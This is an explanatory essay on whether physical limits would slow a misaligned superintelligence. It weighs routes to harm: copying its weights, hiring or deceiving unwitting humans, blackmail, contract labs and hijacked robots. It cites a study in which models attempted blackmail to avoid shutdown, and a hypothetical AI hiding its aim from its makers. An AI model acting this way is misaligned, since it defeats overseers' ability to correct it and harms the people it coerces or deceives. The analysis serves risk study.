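# Do physical limits slow a misaligned superintelligence, and does internet access speed up the harm?

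## What is in dispute?

A misaligned superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds any human at nearly all mental work and pursues goals its makers did not intend. Nobody has built one. Researchers who take the prospect seriously disagree about how much harm it could do, partly because they disagree about how much physical limits would slow it. Some writers conclude that it could do only slow and limited harm, because an AI is a computer program with no hands and runs on machines that people own, power and repair. Others reply that a program with an internet connection can copy itself to other computers, hire people and control machines, so lacking hands would hold it back very little.

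### An AI in a data center

Suppose a company trains a very capable AI to plan its drug research and runs it in a data center, a building with thousands of networked computers. Training is inexact, and in this case it leaves the AI with an aim that nobody at the company chose, to get as much computing power as possible. The company would retrain or delete the AI if it found out, so the AI has a reason to hide the aim and to look for computers elsewhere. How far could it get from inside the building?

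In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a much larger version of this situation, in which millions of copies of one model work at 10 to 100 times human speed and each is more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The drug-research AI is misaligned because it has an aim that nobody chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a tendency to use capabilities in ways that go against what people intend or value. A misaligned AI need not be malicious, and it may do no harm. The report separately defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Much of the dispute is about whether misalignment can lead to loss of control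 when the AI has no body.

Physically, the AI consists of a file and a powered computer. The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. To produce an answer, the computer must run an input through these weights. This process, called inference, requires memory, specialized chips and electricity, so a stored copy of the weights does nothing on its own. The weights can be sent over a network like any other file, but the AI can run in a new location only if a suitable computer with power is already there.

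A bare model answers a question and stops. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Internet access determines what an agent can reach. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes every channel open to a person who works remotely, so the AI can send messages, order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. Without a connection, the same agent could reach only the computers inside its own building, and some people propose keeping dangerous systems disconnected.

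Writers define superintelligence differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it by mental performance, as an intellect far beyond the human level in almost every field. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, adopt this definition and point out that it covers planning and persuasion. It does not include physical means of acting, such as limbs or factories. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, assumes systems that can also act in the physical world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this merges understanding with acting, and the objection is fair for the present question. If intelligence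 includes steering the world, a superintelligence can act on the world by definition, which settles in advance whether lacking a body would limit it. Bostrom's narrower definition leaves that question open.

### The limits people point to

The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the skeptical case in 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. Taking over the world requires workers, infrastructure and natural resources, he argued, and a rogue AI would begin with none of them. Lee and other writers appeal to five kinds of limit:

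- The AI has no body. It cannot pull a cable, load a centrifuge or lock a door. Amodei calls this the best possible counterargument to his own worry, though he thinks that robots and human helpers could make up for it.
- It needs energy and chips. Inference stops when the power does, and people run the power stations and make the chips. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument that a superintelligence would therefore have reason to keep humanity alive, much as humans need the plants that make oxygen.
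- Physical processes take time. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so an experiment on them may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can shorten, as Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).
- Weapons and machines need materials and factories. Lee gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible. Building one took the US government tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars.
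- People have to cooperate. An AI might trick somebody into sending it money, Lee allows, but a large project would need accomplices who help for months or years and tell neither friends nor family.

These limits overlap. An AI with enough willing helpers could have them do physical work and build things, so human cooperation matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, although helpers would not make a bacterial culture grow any faster.

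### Reach, speed and size

The dispute covers three separate questions: whether the AI can act on the physical world at all (reach), how fast the harm would come once it acts (speed), and how large the harm could become (size). Because these questions are separate, it is easy to show that one of these limits is real and then claim too much for it. For example, showing that an AI can hire a courier settles something about reach but nothing about speed, and showing that a weapon would take ten years to build does not establish that the weapon would be small.

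A physical limit can slow an AI's spread without reducing the number of computers it eventually reaches. Suppose the drug-research AI gets a copy of its weights out of the building, and one million computers elsewhere are powerful enough to run it and poorly secured enough to let it in. If each copy makes one more copy a day, the number of copies doubles daily. Twenty doublings turn 1 into 1,048,576, so the AI fills all one million computers in about twenty days, ignoring the slowdown as free computers grow scarce. If the weights are a very large file and the connections are poor, each round of copying might instead take thirty days. The AI would then need about 600 days to fill the same one million computers.

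Scarce hardware would do the reverse. If only a thousand of the computers had enough memory for the model, ten doublings would fill them. At one doubling a day, the spread would end within ten days and be a thousand times smaller.

Twenty months is long enough for people to notice what is happening and act, but the poor connections would reduce the size of the harm only if people did so and succeeded. Lee relies on such a response when he predicts that any AI takeover would be "a gradual, multi-decade process" that leaves plenty of time to change course. Amodei argues that limits that are tight in the short run, other than the laws of physics, may loosen later as intelligence finds ways around them. For instance, a new laboratory method might replace slow experiments on live animals.

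The size of the possible harm also depends on the scale used to judge it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on whether an AI could kill every human being. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he concludes that this would be very hard but possible. The AI would need the aim of causing extinction, and it would face several of the limits above. It would have to control key physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep going with no humans left to support it. By Vermeer's arithmetic, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people worldwide would still leave more than 800,000 alive. His study would count that as a failed attempt at extinction, so its finding does not mean that an AI could do only modest harm.

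### Singularism and physicalism

Lee also named the two camps. "Singularism" alludes to the singularity, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a point beyond which nobody can foresee the future, and to Bostrom's "singleton", an AI or other entity that gains control over the world. Singularists hold that a superintelligence could become powerful enough to kill everyone, and many of them expect this within months, weeks or even days of AI systems starting to improve themselves rapidly. They think such a system would be clever enough to overcome its lack of a body or a factory, and that the outcome depends almost entirely on its goals.

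Physicalists hold that superior intelligence is not enough to control the physical world. They think an AI would need resources that people already hold and would gain them slowly, if at all, so people can limit the damage by keeping control of power plants, factories and weapons. Lee accepts that machines will outthink people and finds it "entirely plausible" that they will then speed up their own improvement, but he disagrees with the singularists about what would happen after that.

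His second label has a different meaning in philosophy, where physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. That view has no bearing on whether an AI could take over, and a singularist can hold it without contradiction.

Bostrom's book did much to frame the dispute. By Lee's count, it has less than three pages on how a takeover might happen in practice, and they describe two scenarios. In one, the AI creates self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology that spreads across the world before people understand what is happening. In the other, it makes a virus that wipes out humanity. Bostrom offered both as illustrations and warned readers not to fixate on the details, reasoning that a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human can.

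Bostrom's abstraction makes some sense, because a spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict a single move. Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess analogy repeatedly. Lee replies in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025) that chess players start with equal pieces, while a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. But the abstraction also makes the claim hard to test, since showing that one scenario would be slow does not count against a plan that nobody has described.

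Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about their claim that a superintelligence would gain enough power to kill everyone. Lee calls it the weakest link in their argument, while *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, calls it their strongest claim. But that reviewer assumes an AI that "can do anything that any human has ever done", which already grants it a good deal of power.

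More evidence could narrow this kind of disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about the risks of AI and to find the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagreed. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, and another 26 percent were about forecasts. Present facts accounted for 19 percent, half of what one would expect from how often the guests appealed to facts, and values for 11 percent. Podcast guests are hardly a random sample, and language models did the sorting. Still, the pattern fits the dispute over physical limits, since both sides would regard a takeover as a disaster and both know that a model in a data center has no body.

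Nielsen, who fits neither camp, thinks the danger is the power that superintelligent systems confer, whoever ends up wielding it. He does not deny that an AI could go rogue, but he thinks the argument over whether AIs will escape human control draws attention away from that danger. He also accepts that even a superintelligence is subject to physics, chemistry, biology and economics. His main example is a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a lethal airborne virus and to help make and release it. The cultist can work in a laboratory, so the AI does not need to break out of its data center, and its lack of hands and helpers is no longer much of a limit. The virus would still take time to grow, and somebody would still have to buy the equipment.

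## How could an AI without a body get physical work done?

The cultist in Nielsen's example wants to release a virus and is willing to do the laboratory work. The drug-research AI has no such volunteer, so if its aim requires a rented building, a delivery or a new machine, someone or something else has to do the physical work.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI without a body would easily find ways to get physical work done. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an entry on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI is not trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can talk to users or reach the internet. It could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask them for help, and it could take over robots. The entry compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison.

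Like a jailed gang boss, an AI without a body could get physical work done by giving orders to other people. But a boss usually builds his gang before his arrest, and its members know him, owe him favors and fear one another. An AI that had just escaped its data center would have no gang, and building one would be the hard part.

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky's version of the argument does not require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he assumes AIs that can do roughly what a remote worker can and whose advantage comes from their numbers. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He asks readers to imagine a similar number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. The AIs would need an "AI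 headquarters" safe from shutdown. Human allies would rent the servers and buy the property in their own names, so the authorities might see nothing unusual. Karnofsky calls these details speculative. He also assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity, so his argument addresses whether they could win, not whether they would try.

### Paying people

A hired worker does not have to like the employer or share its aims. The AI supplies money, instructions and some way of checking the result, and the worker does the physical work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects, and could therefore use those people to commit physical crimes.

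Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, which lets them post tasks through software and advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. One agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was low and paid a person to bring more, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed there on February 20. Ninety-nine came through software channels and the rest through the website. The median pay was $25 per worker. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, so there was no shortage of willing workers.

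There was much less work for them to do. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 listings from the end of May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Just under half required physical action, and requesters had already cancelled more than half. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and nobody can verify those labels. Two rival services had one listing between them. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in October that people who run or use agents still posted most of the listings. A reporter looked for work there for two days and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

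An employer that cannot visit the site also depends on workers for evidence that they did the job. In YeckehZaare's sample, employers asked for photographs in 37 percent of listings and for proof of the worker's identity in 31 percent. Workers can fake photographs, and they may back out if they have to give their names.

Employing people for longer periods is a harder test for an AI. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff, whom it supervises through security cameras, email and a phone line. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that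 another agent, at Andon Labs' café in Sweden, advertised for a barista, screened résumés and interviewed applicants by phone.

Both agents made odd mistakes. Luna wrote an attendance policy, forgot it, and let one employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts before the lab's staff told it to look up its own rules. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a menu of countries, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The café agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. By August the shop had made no profit. These agents are far short of superintelligence, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how well a superintelligence would manage its staff.

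Other obstacles were unrelated to the AI's ability. The lease legally required a human notary, and Andon Labs' staff helped with the signing and the permits. The lab is the workers' legal employer, and its staff reviewed and carried out the dismissal of the employee who had been late. An AI acting against its owner would have no company to help with this. It would need a false identity or a person willing to lend a real one, which is why the headquarters Karnofsky describes depends on human allies.

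### Persuading and deceiving people

People also help without being paid. Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco in June 2025 for an event that a group of AI agents had organized to celebrate a story the agents had written. The agents made the slides, the sign-up form and the website, and recruited a host through Twitter.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* also records how much help the agents needed. One agent invented a budget and then a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents spent four days looking for the list even though several people told them it did not exist. When they still had no venue after 20 days, the project's staff told them to pick a park. The volunteer host, Larissa Schiavo, writes in *Primary Hope* that she set out without confirmation, with her own satellite internet connection, and received the slides 22 minutes before she was due to arrive. The agents supplied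 the idea and the invitations, and Schiavo's patience made up for many of their mistakes.

Newer models had already outclassed several of those by the time researchers measured how persuasive the newer ones were. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader. On British policy questions, the AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations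 for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. The advantage therefore seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, which a superintelligence could certainly do.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, not just change their minds. The study involved 14,779 adults in the UK and conversations that averaged seven minutes. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An AI might therefore recruit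 more helpers by finding people who already partly agree with it than by trying to convert those who don't. However, the participants were taking a paid survey, and signing a petition takes almost no effort.

Lee thinks a large project would need long-term, secret help, which is a much larger commitment. In Understanding AI, he argues that people trust old friends more than strangers, trust those who resemble them, and find conversation in person more persuasive than calls or emails. A superintelligence would have no friends or family and couldn't meet anyone in person, so he finds it hard to imagine it inspiring that kind of loyalty in a significant number of people.

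The persuasion experiments show that an AI can be more persuasive than skilled humans when both are limited to text, but they did not compare it with a friend talking in person or require anyone to keep a secret afterward.

The campaign to save GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, comes closer to the loyalty Lee has in mind. When OpenAI switched it off in August 2025, many users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's own researchers. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. If Anyone Builds It stresses that the model had only flattered users by habit and had not been trying to win followers. Some users had become attached to it over months without ever meeting it in person. But they campaigned openly, with little to lose, for a product they enjoyed, and hiding a crime from one's family would require far more loyalty.

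An AI could also make up for poor odds by asking more people. If one person in 10,000 would become a reliable accomplice, an AI that talked to a million people a day would find a hundred accomplices daily. But the other 999,900 would have turned it down, and any of them could go to the police. The AI could lower that risk by sounding people out before asking for anything suspicious, but the need for secrecy still seems to make recruiting on this scale harder.

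### Helpers who do not know what they are helping with

The usual reply to Lee is that most helpers would not need to be loyal because they would not know what they were part of. The AI would split its project into errands that each look innocent, and only the AI would see how they fit together.

People accept errands without an explanation. Pérez Colomé describes a RentAHuman listing that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, and somebody did it. Workers on the site see the task but not its purpose. They also cannot reliably tell who is hiring them, because the site's data labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar examined, including all 99 that came through software. The agent Luna even failed to tell its two employees up front in their interviews that their boss would be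 an AI, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

Walking in circles is harmless, so the Porto listing does not show that people would do a task that looked dangerous. Screening could also catch the cruder requests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple text rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings as suspect with one false alarm, though the site had no such screening at the time. Rules like these depend on suspicious wording, so they would catch little from an AI that had divided its project well.

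Lee's example of a large project, the atomic bomb, supports the reply better than he acknowledges. Most of the tens of thousands of people who worked on it did not know they were helping to build a bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, operators watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium, and their supervisors did not tell them what the machines were for. But the US government ran the project, with guarded sites, wartime secrecy laws and a core of scientists and officers who knew its purpose. Some of them passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

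A superintelligence could fill much of that core with copies of itself, which have no families to confide in. This weakens Lee's objection considerably, since he expects human accomplices to do the planning as well as the physical work. Copies would be less useful on site, where someone has to understand enough to respond when a pump leaks or an inspector asks what the building is for. Skilled workers also tend to recognize what they are making. Unwitting helpers could probably do much of the work on a project that uses ordinary parts and deliveries, but if specialists had to assemble something strange, the project would still need a few people who knew its purpose or had stopped asking about it.

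### Blackmail

An AI could blackmail someone into doing physical work by threatening to reveal a secret. An AI with access to a company's email is well placed to do this, because the email may contain secrets about people who hold keys, passwords or signing authority. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested whether models would resort to blackmail. They gave models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm, where each model could read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of the runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The result shows that a model may make such a threat, but because the executive was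 fictional, the experiment didn't test whether a real person would obey.

Unlike someone who unwittingly runs errands for an AI, a blackmail victim knows they are being coerced and has every reason to look for a way out. Confessing to a spouse or calling the police may end the AI's hold at once. A crime boss can also have a victim hurt, but an AI without helpers can only expose the secret, and after that it has nothing left to threaten with. Blackmail therefore looks better suited to getting a single task done than to running a workforce.

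### Laboratories and factories for hire

Many firms already sell specialized work to customers who never visit. Machine shops cut parts from drawings sent over the internet, contract laboratories run experiments to order, and other companies make DNA with the sequence a customer specifies. The AI would supply the design and the payment, and the firm's staff and machines would do the physical work.

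The drug-research AI would be well placed to use this route, because its job already involves ordering experiments. An unusual order might pass as part of the research if nobody at the company read it closely. Karnofsky describes similar "fakery" on a larger scale, in which AIs make a company's systems appear to be earning money while using its servers for themselves.

If Anyone Builds It suggests that a superintelligence might need no robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". This assumes that design is the hard part and that two people could do the rest by following good instructions. Lee concedes that an AI might trick someone into making a virus in an existing laboratory. He is more skeptical about the microscopic building machines that some singularists imagine. A 2006 scientific review found that nobody could reliably predict whether they were feasible, and he expects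 the first ones to require large laboratories and many skilled engineers.

Laboratory work in biology depends on practical skill that is hard to put into instructions, and when an experiment fails, the person at the bench has to notice why. Patient coaching from a superintelligence might make up for some of a worker's inexperience.

Order screening is another obstacle. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. Comparing sequences is less effective against new threats because it relies on their resemblance to known ones. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past screening software, and that an update then caught most of them. Checking the customer can work even when the sequence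 is unfamiliar, but it offers less protection when the assistants already work for a reputable laboratory. The protection from screening also depends partly on how many suppliers do it, and not all of them do.

### Controlling robots

An AI could control robots through their software and do physical work without a human helper's consent. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a good enough AI could get far more out of existing machines after taking control of them by hacking or by deceiving their operators.

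Security researchers have already found ways to hijack robots. In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, contained an undocumented remote-access service that let anyone with the right key reach connected robots over the internet. Later that year they published a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of newer Unitree robots, including humanoids. The flaw let an attacker within radio range take full control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby.

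An AI that exploits flaws like these can use the robot only for what the robot is able to do, which may not be much. A standard Go1 can walk and film, but it has no arms. Lee points out that most industrial robots do one job in one factory, and that few if any could repair an overhead power line or replace a failing server. There are also far fewer robots than human workers, and robots break down and need people to fix them. Many other useful machines can't be controlled by software at all. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, joked at a business conference that the company had yet to find a coffee maker that a program could operate.

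In 2023, Lee expected robots to become more capable over the following decades. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that companies might put their AIs in charge of whole fleets of robots. Such an AI would not need to exploit a security flaw, and the work it could do would depend on which robots its owner had bought.

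## How much do experiments and construction slow a fast thinker?

An AI that has hired workers, rented a laboratory or taken over robots can get physical work done, but the work still takes time. If the drug-research AI needs a technology that does not exist yet, someone has to run experiments, build the technology and fix the problems that testing reveals.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the skeptical argument in 2008. The Technium's *Thinkism* supposes that people recognize a smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, and asks what happens the next day. The enthusiasts Kelly quotes expect it to work out how proteins fold within hours, email rush orders to laboratories and have the parts of a self-assembling machine two days later. Kelly's answer is "not much", and he calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He argues that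 nobody can learn how a cell ages by reading everything ever published about cells, because the literature doesn't contain the answer, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, he argues. A simulated cell can run fast, but someone still has to check it against a real cell, which takes time.

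Kelly accepts that such an AI would speed up science. His argument works well against the claim that a transformation could take two days. But he also tells readers that they need not worry about a transformation in their lifetimes. To support that, he would have to show how long the experiments take, and he doesn't try to.

Amodei treats the slowdown as a matter of degree. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that is short of something other than intelligence gains little from more intelligence. Besides the slow pace of the physical world, he names four constraints. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and institutions get in the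 way. Physics also sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Laws and institutions may slow a misaligned AI less than they slow legitimate research. A new medicine spends years in clinical trials because it has to be safe, but a weapon doesn't have to be. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) treats laws and institutions as tighter constraints than Amodei does, and so predicts slower progress. That is a good reason to expect slow cures but a weaker reason to expect slow harm, since an AI willing to break the law could skip permits and safety tests. It would still have to hide what it was doing, which would also take time.

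Amodei thinks many delays in biology come from a shortage of good ideas. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but by his account it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used as a general tool for editing genes. He estimates that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

### Amdahl's law

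Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only so much, because the rest still runs at the old speed. For a research project, let *p* be the share of the time that goes on thinking and *s* the factor by which thinking gets faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

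S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the drug-research AI wants a new device that would take a human team ten months, with eight months of thinking and two of building and testing, so *p* is 0.8. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in 0.08 months, or about two and a half days. The physical work would still take two months, so the project would take 2.08 months, which is 4.8 times faster. Thinking infinitely fast would save only another two and a half days. Halving the physical work instead would save a month, bringing the total to 1.08 months.

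The answer depends heavily on how much of the project is thinking:

| Share of the ten months spent thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.05 months | 5 months |
| 80% | 2.08 months | 2 months |
| 95% | 18 days | 15 days |
| 99% | 6 days | 3 days |

Nobody knows which row applies to a project that nobody has done before. The formula also holds the physical work fixed, an assumption that most people who expect a fast takeover reject. They think a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than a human team and would run more of them at once.

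### How fast people have built new things

In Understanding AI, Lee uses the atomic bomb to challenge the idea that a brilliant design gives its inventor a weapon. Szilard did not build a bomb on his own. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it, and six years later a different president decided how to use the bomb.

The project's accounts support Lee. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, took about 4 percent of the money. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, took more than 80 percent. Money is only a rough guide to time, but a cleverer team at Los Alamos would still have had to wait for the uranium. The project also shows that good theory can replace a lot of testing. The physicists trusted the simpler uranium design so completely that they didn't explode one before Hiroshima, though they did test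 the more complicated plutonium design.

*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, looks at many more projects, starting with a list of fast ones compiled by Patrick Collison. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days. NASA launched Apollo 8 toward the moon 134 days after deciding to send it there. Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But all of these projects built on decades of earlier work, and *Contra EY* argues that an AI inventing something truly new would be in the position of the Wright brothers. They needed four years to build an airplane that flew, and mass production took another 23. The first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthetic mRNA. On this basis, *Contra EY* predicts that it would take at least 30 years before an AI stopped needing humans to do physical work.

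These intervals exaggerate the physical limit, because few people were working on the problem for much of the time. *Contra EY* counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the bombing of Hiroshima, but nobody could have started on a bomb before the discovery of fission in December 1938, and from then it took less than seven years. A reader commenting on the essay makes the same objection and suggests counting from when people begin working on a problem in earnest. Counted that way, 30 years seems to reflect human priorities more than a physical minimum.

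Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a better guide, because everyone involved was in a hurry. Moderna settled the design in about two days. Even if an AI had done that instantly, the first batch would have arrived on day 43 instead of day 45. Trials and authorization then took until December 2020, but someone making a weapon would skip those steps.

Manufacturing also takes time. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter who says that turning raw materials into finished computer chips takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks, even in plants that already have all the specialized machinery. Making something else in those plants requires physically changing the machines. The commenter can easily imagine a superintelligence shortening the cycle, but it would first have to use the existing slow machines to build faster ones.

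### What nobody can predict

An AI that could predict exactly what would happen would not need to experiment. Exact prediction is impossible for some systems, including pinball. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) models the game as a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks.

Two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, so they leave at slightly different angles, and the gap between them widens on the way to the next disk. If the disks have radius *R* and are a distance *L* apart, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2*L*/*R*. Heninger uses disks with a radius of 2 centimeters, 5 centimeters apart, so the factor is 5. After *N* bounces the gap is at least 5^N times its starting size. An error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a meter, grows to 2.4 centimeters after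 12 bounces, which is enough for one ball to hit the center of the next disk while the other misses it.

Quantum mechanics rules out aiming a ball much more precisely than that, so no intelligence can predict where it will be after a dozen bounces. The error grows fivefold with each bounce, so even short of that limit, measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

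*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that this kind of argument would apply equally to humans, who make plans that work in the same chaotic world. Heninger himself explains that good pinball players work around the chaos by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps where they know what it will do. The research group AI Impacts, which published his piece, adds that the statistics of a chaotic motion may be predictable even when the motion isn't. For example, a bomb designer can calculate the explosion without knowing which atom will split next.

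Chaos sets no minimum time for causing a disaster. It would defeat a plan that depended on predicting exactly what forty particular people will do next spring, and it makes some simulations drift from reality, so someone has to check their results by observation. But an AI that wanted to do harm could pick methods that work however the details turn out, and adjust as it went.

### Learning more from fewer experiments

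Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, published in 2008, the same year as Kelly's essay, makes the opposite case. The stars begin to flicker, one bit per second, over a world where Einsteins are common. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, then starts again ten years later. The bits turn out to be pictures from another universe, where slow-witted aliens experience the events of the story as three days. Because everyone on Earth has a decade to think about each picture, people work out much of that universe's physics by the third one. Eventually they persuade the aliens to connect them to the aliens' internet, design some molecules and trick one of the aliens into mixing the contents of a few vials.

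Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that data can reveal only so much, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But at that limit, twenty well-chosen bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and scientists need far more data than that.

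*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* disputed the claim about the apple in 2023. One problem with the claim is that relativistic effects near the Earth's surface are about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to record, so the video would fit Newton's simpler theory just as well. Yudkowsky says only that the AI would consider general relativity, and he expects it might still rank Newton's theory higher. The AI would need other data to decide between the two theories. Einstein had such data, because astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and general relativity accounted for the discrepancy without a new experiment.

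The best argument for Yudkowsky's view is probably that laboratories and observatories have already published far more data than any person can read. An AI that read all of it would start with the results of experiments other people had already waited for. But how a particular protein behaves inside a particular cell depends on accidents of evolution, so if nobody has measured it, the AI may have to.

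Simulation can fill some of the gaps. Lee and his readers debated this under one of his articles at Understanding AI. He said that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but that somebody would still have to build and test it. He argued that every practical simulation leaves things out, and that only a physical test can show whether it left out something important. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specifications. A reader replied that engineers rely on calculations instead of building trial skyscrapers, and that even a completely new design stands the first time.

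The skyscraper is a strong example, but it works because engineers have spent more than a century testing steel and concrete. It suggests that an AI could get by with very few tests when combining familiar parts in new ways, but would need more when the parts themselves were new. A designer can also choose parts that are easy to predict. A comment on *Contra EY* suggests that an AI designing proteins would avoid those whose shapes it could not calculate, even if that made the design clumsier.

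An AI could also run its experiments side by side. A commenter on *A mini-rant about AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a superintelligence learning from trillions of tiny experiments on chips. Running experiments in parallel saves less time when some depend on the results of others. A hundred week-long experiments take almost two years one after another. If they are independent and there is room for all of them, they take a week. If the AI needs ten rounds, each planned from the results of the last, they take ten weeks, even with extra equipment. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

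### The case of molecular nanotechnology

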